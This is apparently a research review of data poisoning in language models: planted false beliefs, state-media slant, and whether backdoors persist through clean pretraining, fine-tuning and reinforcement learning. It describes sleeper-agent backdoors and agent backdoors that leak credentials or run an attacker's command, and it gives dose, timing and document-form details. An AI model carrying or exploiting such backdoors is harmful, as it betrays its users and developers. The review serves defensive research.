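When the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, the models accepted the claims about equally often. This supports the formula's assumption that statements count equally, at least when the documents all agree. It doesn't show what would happen if reliable sources contradicted unreliable ones in the same corpus.

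### How deep an implanted belief goes

Besides testing whether the models repeated a claim, Slocum and colleagues gave them practical tasks, asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning it, and asked for rough numerical estimates that depended on it. For the cake claim, these included a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

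The models often reasoned from the planted claims. For example, one that had learned the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Models trained on many paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but applied the claim much less often on indirect ones. A test that only checks whether a model repeats a claim would not detect this difference.

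For comparison, the researchers put a persuasive description of the false claim in the model's instructions instead of training on it. The model then used the claim in its answers but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents abandoned it much less often. Most kept to the claim when told that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, and also when a second model argued against it for four turns. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently help it recover the truth.

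The obvious errors were again the exception. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Whether the model "believes" the law depends on the question, so a single success rate for belief manipulation can be misleading.

Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by their activations. For all but the most obviously false planted claims, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

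A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in one 8-billion-parameter model, trained probes on all the topics but one, and tested them on the remaining one. The probes recognised most of the false claims but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. These are the claims with the least opposing text. A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, since the probe may pick up on other peculiarities of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words that express surprise.

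In tests with several families of open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the planted claims about as readily as smaller ones, or more so. If the same holds in pretraining, a larger model's greater knowledge wouldn't by itself protect it from false claims.

Opinions learned in training can also affect a model's answers to other questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations had less effect on broader questions the further they were from the training topics, but still changed the results of a gender bias test.

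### State media as an influence on political answers

A government that publishes large amounts of text can influence a model's training data without intending to. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in China, where the government writes scripts that newspapers publish as ordinary articles. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents: scripted articles, other news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web pages. They then post-trained each version in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system.

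All three sets made the answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. If the articles had no effect, the figure would be 50%. A slight difference in tone could decide a comparison, so the 80% figure is not the share of answers that praised the government.

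Some differences were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web pages both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The version trained on the other state-controlled news also answered that China is not an autocracy, but described its political system as a hybrid.

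The comparison with news on the same topics and dates rules out the subject matter as the only cause, but it doesn't identify what made the scripted articles more effective. They may have been more favourable, or their repeated phrases may have been easier to learn. The experiment measured only the slant of free answers, so it can't show whether the model would reason from the claims in other tasks.

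Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text, so there was little to counter a few thousand articles. This fits the prediction about obscure topics, applied to a whole language instead of a topic. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages that share tokens with it, especially Japanese. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be greatest where an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in training data and used mainly in one country.

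The competing-evidence formula also shows why media control is so effective. An ordinary attacker can only add documents, which raises k, but a government can also suppress other people's, which lowers m. If 100 documents on a topic repeat the official line and 300 don't, the official share is 25%. Doubling the official documents raises it to 40%, and so does removing half of the others.

The overall share of state text in a corpus also understates its influence. In one public web corpus, documents that overlapped substantially with state-coordinated media made up 1.64% of all Chinese documents but 3% to 24% of those that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

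Waight and colleagues looked for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data is secret, by asking the same questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers after translation into one language. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When a language model judged the answers, it rated the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable 84.0% of the time for the more capable GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Claude models showed a similar difference. Questions from real users gave the same pattern.

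They then extended the comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with a less free press, models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language, relative to English.

These audits are much weaker evidence of causation than the training experiment. Chinese text might be more favourable to China even without state influence, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the results taken together. The training experiment shows that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how much of the slant in any commercial model comes from it.

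### Whether the count or the fraction matters for beliefs

No published study seems to have tested a fixed count against a fixed fraction for beliefs planted during pretraining. The existing experiments each vary something else:

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Model size | 0.1% poison in 100 billion tokens |
| Churina and colleagues | Share of false statements on each topic | Length of training |
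| Slocum and colleagues, main comparison | Number of false documents | The model and the claims |
| Slocum and colleagues, supplementary experiment | Amount of ordinary web text | 8,000 false documents |
| Waight and colleagues | Number and type of Chinese documents | The original model |

An earlier workshop abstract for *Layer of Truth* mentions experiments that varied both the total number of poisoned tokens and their ratio to clean text, but it gives no figures.

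The supplementary experiment by Slocum and colleagues is the closest to a fixed-count test, although it used fine-tuning. They kept 8,000 false documents and mixed in more web text. The models accepted the claims as before, and the added text only reduced signs of the claims when the models processed unrelated material. As with triggered backdoors, unrelated clean text didn't dilute the planted behaviour. But the web text was a general sample, so it can't have contained much that contradicted the claims. When Churina and colleagues added true statements about the same facts in place of false ones, false answers became much rarer.

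Other evidence is harder to interpret. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, shifts in preference followed the poisoned share rather than the count, but model size also varied. Draganov and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning experiments, but their clean examples weren't chosen to argue against the planted preference.

A decisive experiment would control the true statements as well as the false ones. Researchers could invent facts that appear nowhere else, plant 250 false statements about each, and add 250 true statements for some facts and 2,500 for others. They could then train models of the same size on corpora of 12 and 120 billion tokens that contain the same planted statements. If only competition within the topic matters, the false answer should have a probability of about 50% for facts with 250 true statements and 9% for facts with 2,500,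 in both corpora. If the probability changed with the size of the corpus, unrelated text would matter too.

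## How poisoned behaviour fades under further clean training

Clean text that a model sees before the poison might make the poisoned behaviour harder to learn, and clean text that it sees afterwards might erase what the poison taught. When poisoned documents are scattered throughout training, the model sees clean text before and after each one, so the final result could reflect either effect or both. Experiments can separate the two effects by putting all the poison at one point in training.

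### Clean text before the poison

The most direct test is the Pythia checkpoint experiment, in which a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had no visible effect. Souly and colleagues poisoned three versions of the model that had seen about 11, 22 and 43 tokens per parameter. They trained all three at the learning rate that the original schedule had reached at step 142,000. Each version learned to switch languages within about four fully poisoned batches.

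The test is coarse because four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, and a modest difference in how many scattered documents each version needed could easily go undetected at that dose.

An earlier study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), covers a wider range of training with much smaller doses. Chang, Park and colleagues wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the training of OLMo models after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They measured how much each exposure raised the log probability of the words that completed a fact. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. A control experiment with a constant learning rate gave the same result, so the falling learning rate in the original schedule doesn't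 explain the lack of improvement.

The 7-billion-parameter model learned more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model did. This supports the idea that larger models need fewer poisoned documents because of their size rather than their longer training. But the earliest version of the smaller model behaved erratically, so the finding may not hold near the start of pretraining.

Halder and colleagues found that sensitivity to poison changes as training progresses. But they measured general damage to clean text, and their models kept receiving poison throughout. A model further along in training had seen more clean text and more poison, so their result doesn't show that earlier clean text protects against a backdoor.

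### Clean text after the poison

Clean training after poisoning weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia from its halfway point with three different mixtures until the attack success rate was close to 100%, then continued on clean text for at least 1,700 steps (about 3.6 billion tokens, or 1.2% of a full Pythia run). The success rate fell slowly in all three cases, but by different amounts.

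The three mixtures differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so no single rate of decay describes them. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which way of mixing makes a backdoor last, because they had only three cases.

The differences show that a success rate near 100% is a poor guide to how long the poisoned behaviour will last. If one model gives the German continuation a probability of 99% and another 99.99%, both look fully poisoned, but the behaviour can weaken much more in the second before a test detects any change.

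In a separate run, the researchers gave the version from step 142,000 five poisoned batches and then trained it on clean text for the remaining 1,000 or so steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Near-trigger accuracy recovered over the same steps, so clean training made the backdoor weaker but more precise. Souly and colleagues point out that poison seen early may therefore be harder to detect, since the finished model no longer reacts to phrases that merely resemble the trigger.

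### What logarithmic decay would mean over a long run

Under logarithmic decay, the rate of a poisoned behaviour falls by the same amount each time the number of clean steps grows tenfold. If it falls 10 percentage points between steps 10 and 100, it falls another 10 by step 1,000 and again by step 10,000. Most of the loss comes early, and a backdoor that survived the first thousand steps could survive a whole pretraining run.

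A run of 1,000 steps is too short to establish this, because other curves look almost the same over that range. The table compares three invented curves. The last combines a part that disappears within about a hundred steps with a larger part that halves every 5,000 steps.

| Clean steps | Logarithmic | Power law | Fast part plus slow part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| 100 | 80% | 79% | 80% |
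| 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 62% | 20% |
| 143,000 | 48% | 54% | 0% |

At 1,000 steps the curves are indistinguishable, but over a full Pythia run one backdoor keeps about half its strength and another vanishes.

Over a longer run, models forget most of what they learn from a single ordinary document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares OLMo 2 models trained on one copy of a document with control models that weren't. Both then continued training on identical data, and the trace of the copy peaked and then declined as later training overwrote it.

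In the same experiment, copies from early in the run were about as detectable at the end of training as copies from late in the run. The models may still have forgotten some of what they learned from the early copies. They saw the late copies at a lower learning rate, so they may have learned them less strongly to begin with, which would offset the shorter time for forgetting. Something similar could happen with poison scattered through training, so a strong backdoor at the end doesn't show that the earliest poisoned examples still contribute to it.

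The 1,000 clean steps in the Pythia result came at the end of the schedule, when the learning rate is lowest and each step changes the model least. Chang and colleagues found that their 7-billion-parameter model forgot repeated passages more slowly at its latest checkpoint, but the difference disappeared when they used the same learning rate for every checkpoint. Clean training in the middle of a run might therefore remove a backdoor faster than those last 1,000 steps did.

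Weight decay is another reason to expect a larger loss over a long run. Developers mostly train with AdamW, a method that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step as well as applying the correction from the batch. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, use the fact that this makes the finished parameters a weighted average of all past updates. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the direct contribution of an update shrinks after n further steps to

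(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−ηλn)

If the learning rate η is 0.0003 and the weight decay λ is 0.1, the poison's contribution to the parameters halves about every 23,000 steps. It shrinks by only 3% in 1,000 steps, too little for a backdoor test to detect, but by 99% in 143,000. The shrinkage doesn't depend on overlap between clean and poisoned text, so it would also affect parameters that only the trigger uses. How much the behaviour weakens is less certain, because a model can keep producing the same output with somewhat smaller parameters, and the learning rate usually falls during training, which slows the shrinkage.

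### How models forget facts

Chang and colleagues describe forgetting with a simple rule. They took the gain in log probability at its peak after the last exposure, and measured what fraction of it remained after t further steps:

retention ≈ 1 − a · log₁₀ t

This simplifies their fit, in which the line need not start at exactly 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a was mostly around 0.2, so the model lost about a fifth of the original gain with each tenfold increase in steps. It usually forgot facts more slowly after seeing them in ten different wordings than after seeing the same passage ten times. Poisoned documents whose surrounding text varies are more like the reworded passages.

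If these lines are extended to zero, a fact would be completely lost after roughly 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens. This is a long extrapolation, because the measurements stopped after 1,500 steps, or about 6 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that a fact has a "learnability threshold", meaning that if the model forgets each appearance of the fact before seeing the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts.

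The rule gives another estimate of how much clean text should dilute 250 poisoned documents. If exposures fade with a = 0.2 and are spread evenly over S steps, their average retention at the end is 1 − 0.2(log₁₀ S − 0.434), for S up to 100,000. Exposures more than 100,000 steps old have zero retention. The table assumes batches the size of Pythia's.

| Model and corpus | Training steps | Effective exposures out of 250 |
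|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 2,900 | 99 |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 5,700 | 84 |
| 600 million parameters, 24 billion tokens | 11,400 | 69 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 124,000 | 18 |

For the 600-million-parameter model, the fourfold increase in clean text would raise the number of poisoned documents needed by a little over 40%, a change that the half- and double-data runs might have missed. But at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the 13-billion-parameter model would have had less than a quarter of the smallest model's effective exposures, and it learned the backdoor after slightly fewer poisoned documents. Either the larger model learned several times as much from each document, or the gibberish backdoor faded more slowly than an invented fact does.

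A theorem in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) suggests why a backdoor might fade more slowly. In a simplified network where only one set of weights learns, each step on other text lowers the model's score for the next word of a memorised passage. The drop is smaller when the two texts activate fewer of the same units, as clean text and a rare trigger probably do. The theorem doesn't support logarithmic decay, because the guaranteed drop in this network grows in proportion to the number of steps.

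Forgetting seems to depend more on the number of training steps than on the number of tokens. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the extrapolated point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner when measured in tokens. When measured in steps, it came only about two to five times sooner in the cases that test exact wording at the middle checkpoint. A developer who trains on more text with larger batches may therefore erase less of the poisoned behaviour than one would expect from the extra tokens.

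The speed of forgetting also seems to depend little on how much training came before. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and measured how quickly it forgot recent text at different points. The forgetting curves overlapped fully from 20 billion tokens to 500 billion, or 5,000 tokens per parameter.

Other studies found a broadly similar decline. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the effect of a batch peaked about 25 steps after the model saw it and then declined slowly and continuously. In the timing runs by Wei and colleagues, the model's memory of texts planted 256 times rose until it saw the last copy and then fell.

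A model can also recover something it appeared to have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that email addresses that could no longer be extracted from a model could become extractable again when later training text shared short word sequences with them. A low success rate at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that clean training has erased a backdoor. Hu and colleagues saw their backdoor emerge only after further clean training.

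### Poison at the start, at the end or throughout

Fine-tuning is short enough to test the order of the data over a complete run. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 or 10,000 examples with the jailbreak poison spread evenly, all at the beginning or all at the end. Spreading it evenly worked best. Putting it at the end worked about as well if there were 100 or more poisoned examples. When it came at the beginning, it mostly lost its effect by the end of the run.

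After training on 100,000 further clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was near zero, however many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. At the stated batch size of 32, those examples take about 3,100 steps, although the paper's caption gives 32,000 steps.

The timing of the poisoned examples explains the apparent conflict between this result and the finding that about 20 of them were enough for 50% success in a dataset of 100,000. If 20 poisoned examples are spread evenly through that dataset, one appears about every 150 steps, and the last comes about 150 steps before the end. If all 20 come first, more than 3,000 clean steps follow. The number and share of poisoned examples are the same in both cases, so neither is enough to predict whether the backdoor will be present at the end of training.

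The pretraining runs with 250 poisoned documents resemble the evenly spread case. With random placement, the average gap after the last poisoned document is about 0.4% of the run, or roughly 500 steps for the 13-billion-parameter model. Probably none of the 72 models had a long final stretch of clean text, so their results don't show how well the backdoor would have survived one.

The experiments on order also produced a puzzling result, with 20 poisoned examples working at the beginning of training but not at the end. "Worked" here seems to mean that some of the backdoor survived, since the paper's captions describe early poison as "mostly ineffective".

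Momentum may be part of the answer. Adam and AdamW, the usual optimisers, spread the effect of each batch over the steps that follow. At a common setting, a batch has only 10% of its effect in its own step, 65% within ten steps and 93% within 25. The 20 poisoned examples and the 20 refusals that came with them fill little more than one batch. At the end of training, the run would stop before they had most of their effect. At the beginning, the optimiser has no earlier batches to average over, so the first batch has its full effect immediately. A group of 100 poisoned examples and 100 refusals spans about six steps, which would give momentum more time to build up.

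Momentum can't be the whole explanation. When the poisoned examples came at the end of training, the attack needed fewer of them after 1,000 training examples than after 10,000, though momentum would be much the same in both cases. Training for a few dozen more steps on neutral text after the poison would show how much momentum explains.

A steadily falling learning rate made little difference when the poison was spread evenly through training, but it made poison placed at the end of training ineffective. If the rate falls steadily to zero over 10,000 examples, the model trains on the last 200 at an average of 1% of the starting rate.

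Spreading exposure out may also make what a model learns more durable. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed some of the post-training data into pretraining and found that models forgot it less when developers fine-tuned them on something else. Consistent with this, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 forgot least about the examples that were most predictable to it after pretraining. This is only a correlation, and predictable text may simply be easier to retain. None of the material was poisoned, but if the result carries over, poison scattered through pretraining could last longer than the same poison in a few consecutive batches.

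### Selected data in the last phase of pretraining

Many developers no longer train on one random mixture throughout. In a last phase of pretraining, often called mid-training or annealing, they increase the share of selected data, such as high-quality text, recent text, mathematics or code. If the selection excludes most of the open web, this phase contains few poisoned documents, and the model trains on a long stretch of clean text after the last of them. The assumption that poison is spread randomly through training is then false.

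How much poisoned behaviour this phase could erase depends on the learning rate, which developers usually lower at the same time. If the rate falls linearly to zero over the whole run, the last 10% of steps account for only 1% of the summed learning rate. If it stays constant until the last 10% of steps and then falls linearly to zero, they account for about 5%. A phase with hundreds of billions of clean tokens may therefore change the model less than its size suggests.

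The timing of useful data strongly affects how well a model learns from it. Bergsma and colleagues tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order, to see which parts of training they had retained best. The best-retained batches came late but usually not last, because the early ones had faded and the models learned little from the last ones, when the learning rate was very low. They then trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, placing 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of each run. The models did best at code when this text came at the point of best retention. When the learning rate dropped sharply after 70% of training, this point was before the drop.

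*Straight to Zero* (2025) also found that models whose learning rate fell to zero best fitted batches from slightly before the end of training, whereas models with a constant rate fitted the very last data too closely. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that adding curated text in the last 10% of training improved benchmark scores if the learning rate had stayed high until then. If the rate had been falling throughout training, adding the text slightly lowered scores, perhaps because the rate was by then too low for the model to adapt.

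No published experiment seems to have put a pretraining backdoor through a realistic phase of this kind. The evidence on timing suggests that the outcome would depend on the learning rate schedule. A low rate would leave more of an earlier backdoor in place, but it would also limit what the model could learn from any poison in the selected data. Poison in that data would be a greater concern if the model saw it while the rate was still fairly high, because developers often repeat selected documents and little clean training follows them.

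## What survives fine-tuning into a chatbot or an agent

Poisoned behaviour reaches users of a chatbot or agent only if it survives post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers or, for an agent, on records of successfully completed tasks. Preference training on pairs of better and worse answers often follows. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts the tasks itself, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

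### How post-training differs from more pretraining

Clean pretraining text weakens a backdoor only incidentally. Post-training data is much narrower. It may train directly against the poisoned behaviour, as when a developer teaches a model to refuse the requests an attacker wants it to answer. If the data is unrelated to that behaviour, it may leave the backdoor intact.

Post-training also moves the parameters much less than pretraining does. In the agent study by Hu and colleagues, SFT consisted of five passes through about 144,000 examples, and its summed learning rate was about 0.4% of the total for pretraining. The summed learning rate is only a rough guide to how far a model moves, and this amount of SFT was still enough to turn a text predictor into an agent.

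The three methods also differ in when they push on a behaviour. Suppose a model already gives the right kind of answer with probability p. SFT raises the log-odds of that answer with a force proportional to 1 − p, so at 99.9% it hardly pushes at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, minimises

loss = −ln σ(β(z − z₀)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here z is the logarithm of how many times more probable the model makes the preferred answer than the rejected one, z₀ is its value when DPO begins, and β is a constant. The force on z starts at β/2 whatever z₀ is, so DPO still increases z even if the model already chooses the preferred answer almost every time.

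Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise actions the model takes during training. If a model takes a harmful action only after a trigger, and no training task contains that trigger, the action never occurs, so training never penalises it directly.

### Conflicting results

Zhang and colleagues found that every pretraining attack they tested except jailbreaking survived SFT and DPO. They trained the models to be helpful on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and to be safe on HH-RLHF, a set of paired answers from Anthropic, after filtering out unsafe "preferred" answers from the latter.

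They conclude that safety training overwrote the jailbreak backdoor. But if it had fully restored normal behaviour, the model should also have refused harmful requests that contained the trigger. In the one response they print from their largest model, the model starts to comply and then begins repeating phrases. A classifier of unsafe content would not count that as a success for the attacker.

Souly and colleagues got a more clearly negative result with their language-switching backdoor. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 examples, of which 90 or 180 were poisoned. They treated German output as a stand-in for harmful output, and then ran a "simulated alignment" stage that taught the models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100 its success rate was below 30%, though not zero.

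They also tested Pythia-6.9B, which they had poisoned by resuming pretraining. Some versions first went through instruction training on 52,000 examples. After 250 steps of simulated alignment on 2,000 examples, the success rate fell almost to zero, with or without the instruction training.

The test was artificial, since the corrective data addressed exactly the behaviour the experimenters had planted. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor normally can't target it this way, unless safety training covers the behaviour anyway. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been easy to remove because OpenAI's service probably adjusts relatively few parameters.

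None of this shows whether the 250-document gibberish backdoor would survive post-training, because the 72 models never went through it. The backdoor's 420,000 poisoned tokens also fall between the two lowest doses that Zhang and colleagues tested. Only the higher of those two doses had a clear effect after post-training.

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger, Denison and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted security flaws into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard post-training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. SFT removed them most effectively, particularly from smaller models.

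Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Their experiments show that safety training can fail to remove an already strong backdoor, but they don't show that a few documents in a pretraining corpus could create one that strong.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for a jailbreak backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those requests, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training for harmlessness then reduced that rate almost to zero with either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards answers people would prefer.

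| Study | Poisoned behaviour | Poisoned during | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Pretraining | SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety | Survived |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Pretraining | The same | No measurable loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Fine-tuning | English answers to German questions | Below 30% |
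| Souly and colleagues | Switching to German | Resumed pretraining | English answers to German questions | Near zero |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Flawed code | Fine-tuning | Safety training | Survived |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Fine-tuning | Preference training for harmlessness | Near zero |

The stage at which the poison was introduced doesn't explain which backdoors survive. Poisoning during pretraining and during fine-tuning has in each case produced some backdoors that survived and some that didn't.

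### Whether corrective data explains the difference

In the rows where the backdoor faded, the later training targeted the poisoned behaviour. It taught the models to refuse harmful requests or to answer in English when they might have used German. The gibberish backdoor survived training that was not specifically related to gibberish.

As far as the papers describe it, none of this corrective data contained the trigger. It still worked, even though clean text without the trigger barely dilutes a backdoor in pretraining. A simple model shows how this is possible. Let b be the log-odds of the poisoned behaviour on an ordinary prompt, and let the trigger add t to b. Training without the trigger can lower b while leaving t unchanged, which also lowers b + t, the log-odds when the trigger is present.

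| Stage | b | t | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After poisoning | −5 | 8 | 0.7% | 95% |
| After corrective training | −12 | 8 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |
| After a little more poison | −12 | 11 | 0.0006% | 27% |

The numbers are invented. In the second row, the backdoor almost disappears from the test results even though the model's response to the trigger is as strong as before. In the third row, a small further increase in t brings it back. The same increase in a model with no earlier backdoor would produce the behaviour on only about 0.01% of triggered prompts.

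Sanderson and colleagues found something very similar. When they poisoned the preference data as well as the SFT data, the two attacks together succeeded at doses where each alone failed or fell short. In the PPO version, poisoning 5% of the preference pairs had little effect on an otherwise clean model but activated the backdoor in a model with poisoned SFT. They conclude that clean preference training deactivates such a backdoor rather than eliminating it.

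The model may also explain why the four attacks of Zhang and colleagues fared differently. Safety training lowers b a lot because it is meant to reverse a pretrained model's tendency to answer harmful requests. Gibberish and prompt repetition are rare from the start, so SFT on normal answers has almost nothing to correct. The prompt-repetition attack survived even though it used requests from OpenAssistant, the same collection later used to teach the models to give helpful answers. Training on proper answers to similar requests was evidently not enough to remove it.

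A few examples can change a model's behavior substantially if the model would otherwise get them wrong. A model that normally answers German questions in German makes the "wrong" choice on nearly every example in the simulated alignment, so each example has a large effect. But Souly and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of unrelated examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their experiment doesn't establish how much of the decline came from the content of the corrective data.

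Enough unrelated training can also make a backdoor fade, so corrective data can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments on data order, training on 100,000 harmless instructions, without any further refusals, removed a jailbreak backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Sleeper Agents* is also hard to explain by corrective data, because its backdoor survived safety training that ought to discourage flawed code. The reason may be that training for helpful, honest and harmless answers rarely penalises a subtle flaw in a program, but the models' larger size may have mattered as much.

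### Ordinary training of coding agents

Developers train agents mainly to complete tasks, so agents show more clearly what happens to a backdoor that nobody is trying to remove. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), a different group from Zhang and colleagues, gave coding models a backdoor that made them send out a user's credentials. Here the attacker supplies the whole model and can train it until the backdoor works every time. The developer then fine-tunes it on ordinary software tasks and applies reinforcement learning, using none of the attacker's tasks.

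The table gives the share of 100 triggered situations in which the agent took the harmful action.

| Model | Before the developer's training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion parameters | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The 3,000 SFT updates removed most of the backdoor, even though they did not target it. Their examples involved the same kind of work, in the same agent software, as the attacker's. Clean fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor more when its examples resemble the poisoned ones in everything but the trigger. More SFT on the same data further weakened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model but did not eliminate it.

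Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, although the smaller Qwen2.5 models performed the same or better on ordinary tasks afterward. One would expect so little change if the agent never took the harmful action during training. In tests without the trigger, none of the agents took it in any of 100 situations. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in a task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful action rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six situations out of 100. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether this increase would happen again.

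They also report a similar result from *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025), in which reinforcement learning made agents better at their tasks but left a backdoor essentially unchanged.

Zhan and colleagues also found that a backdoor survived SFT better when it was stronger to begin with and when its gradient conflicted less with the gradient from clean training.

These experiments used fairly little reinforcement learning, 150 steps on a pool of 1,600 tasks. Commercial agents may get much more. Zhan and colleagues describe Composer 2, Cursor's coding agent, as another developer's model that went through continued pretraining, a short SFT stage and large-scale reinforcement learning.

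### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

Hu and colleagues published the first experiment to follow a harmful agent action from pretraining documents to a finished agent. They pretrained their three Qwen3 models with 0.1% poison, then post-trained them entirely on clean data. The main SFT data was split evenly between command-line work and general skills, and they added a smaller set of safety examples. DPO used only safety conversations, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

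The backdoor survived all three stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.0% of prompts after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. For a rare trigger that an attacker must insert, the figures were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

DPO's small effect isn't surprising, because the safety conversations had nothing to do with the command and the summed learning rate of that stage was only about 1/2,000 of that for SFT. The experiment shows that the backdoor survives a light round of unrelated preference training, but it didn't test a heavy round or one in which the harmful command was the rejected answer.

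Allowing 32 attempts also makes a large difference to the results:

| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 | Natural trigger, each attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues choose the looser measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The per-attempt rate is more comparable to the gibberish experiments, which scored single responses. If every attempt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came mostly from a minority of prompts on which the model was much more vulnerable.

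Attack success rose with model size on every measure, but repeated runs varied widely. With the natural trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents scored between 24% and 84%. The three 4-billion-parameter models ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% immediately after pretraining, but all scored above 83% after SFT.

The gap between the two triggers probably exaggerates the difference in their strength. The prompts with the natural trigger asked the agent to set up software, and running an outside command is a fairly ordinary way to do that. The prompts with the rare trigger were unrelated tasks, and the experimenters excluded anything resembling setup work, so the agent had to abandon the user's task to run the attacker's command. Clean models never produced that command on either set, so the prompts alone didn't cause the behaviour, but the setup requests may have made it easier to trigger.

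### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The form of the poisoned documents mattered more than model size. Some documents stated in ordinary prose what should happen after the trigger, while others demonstrated it in a conversation. In the 4-billion-parameter agents, documents that stated the rule led to the 92.7% success rate with the natural trigger and 10.5% with the rare one, while demonstrations led to 3.2% and 0.0%.

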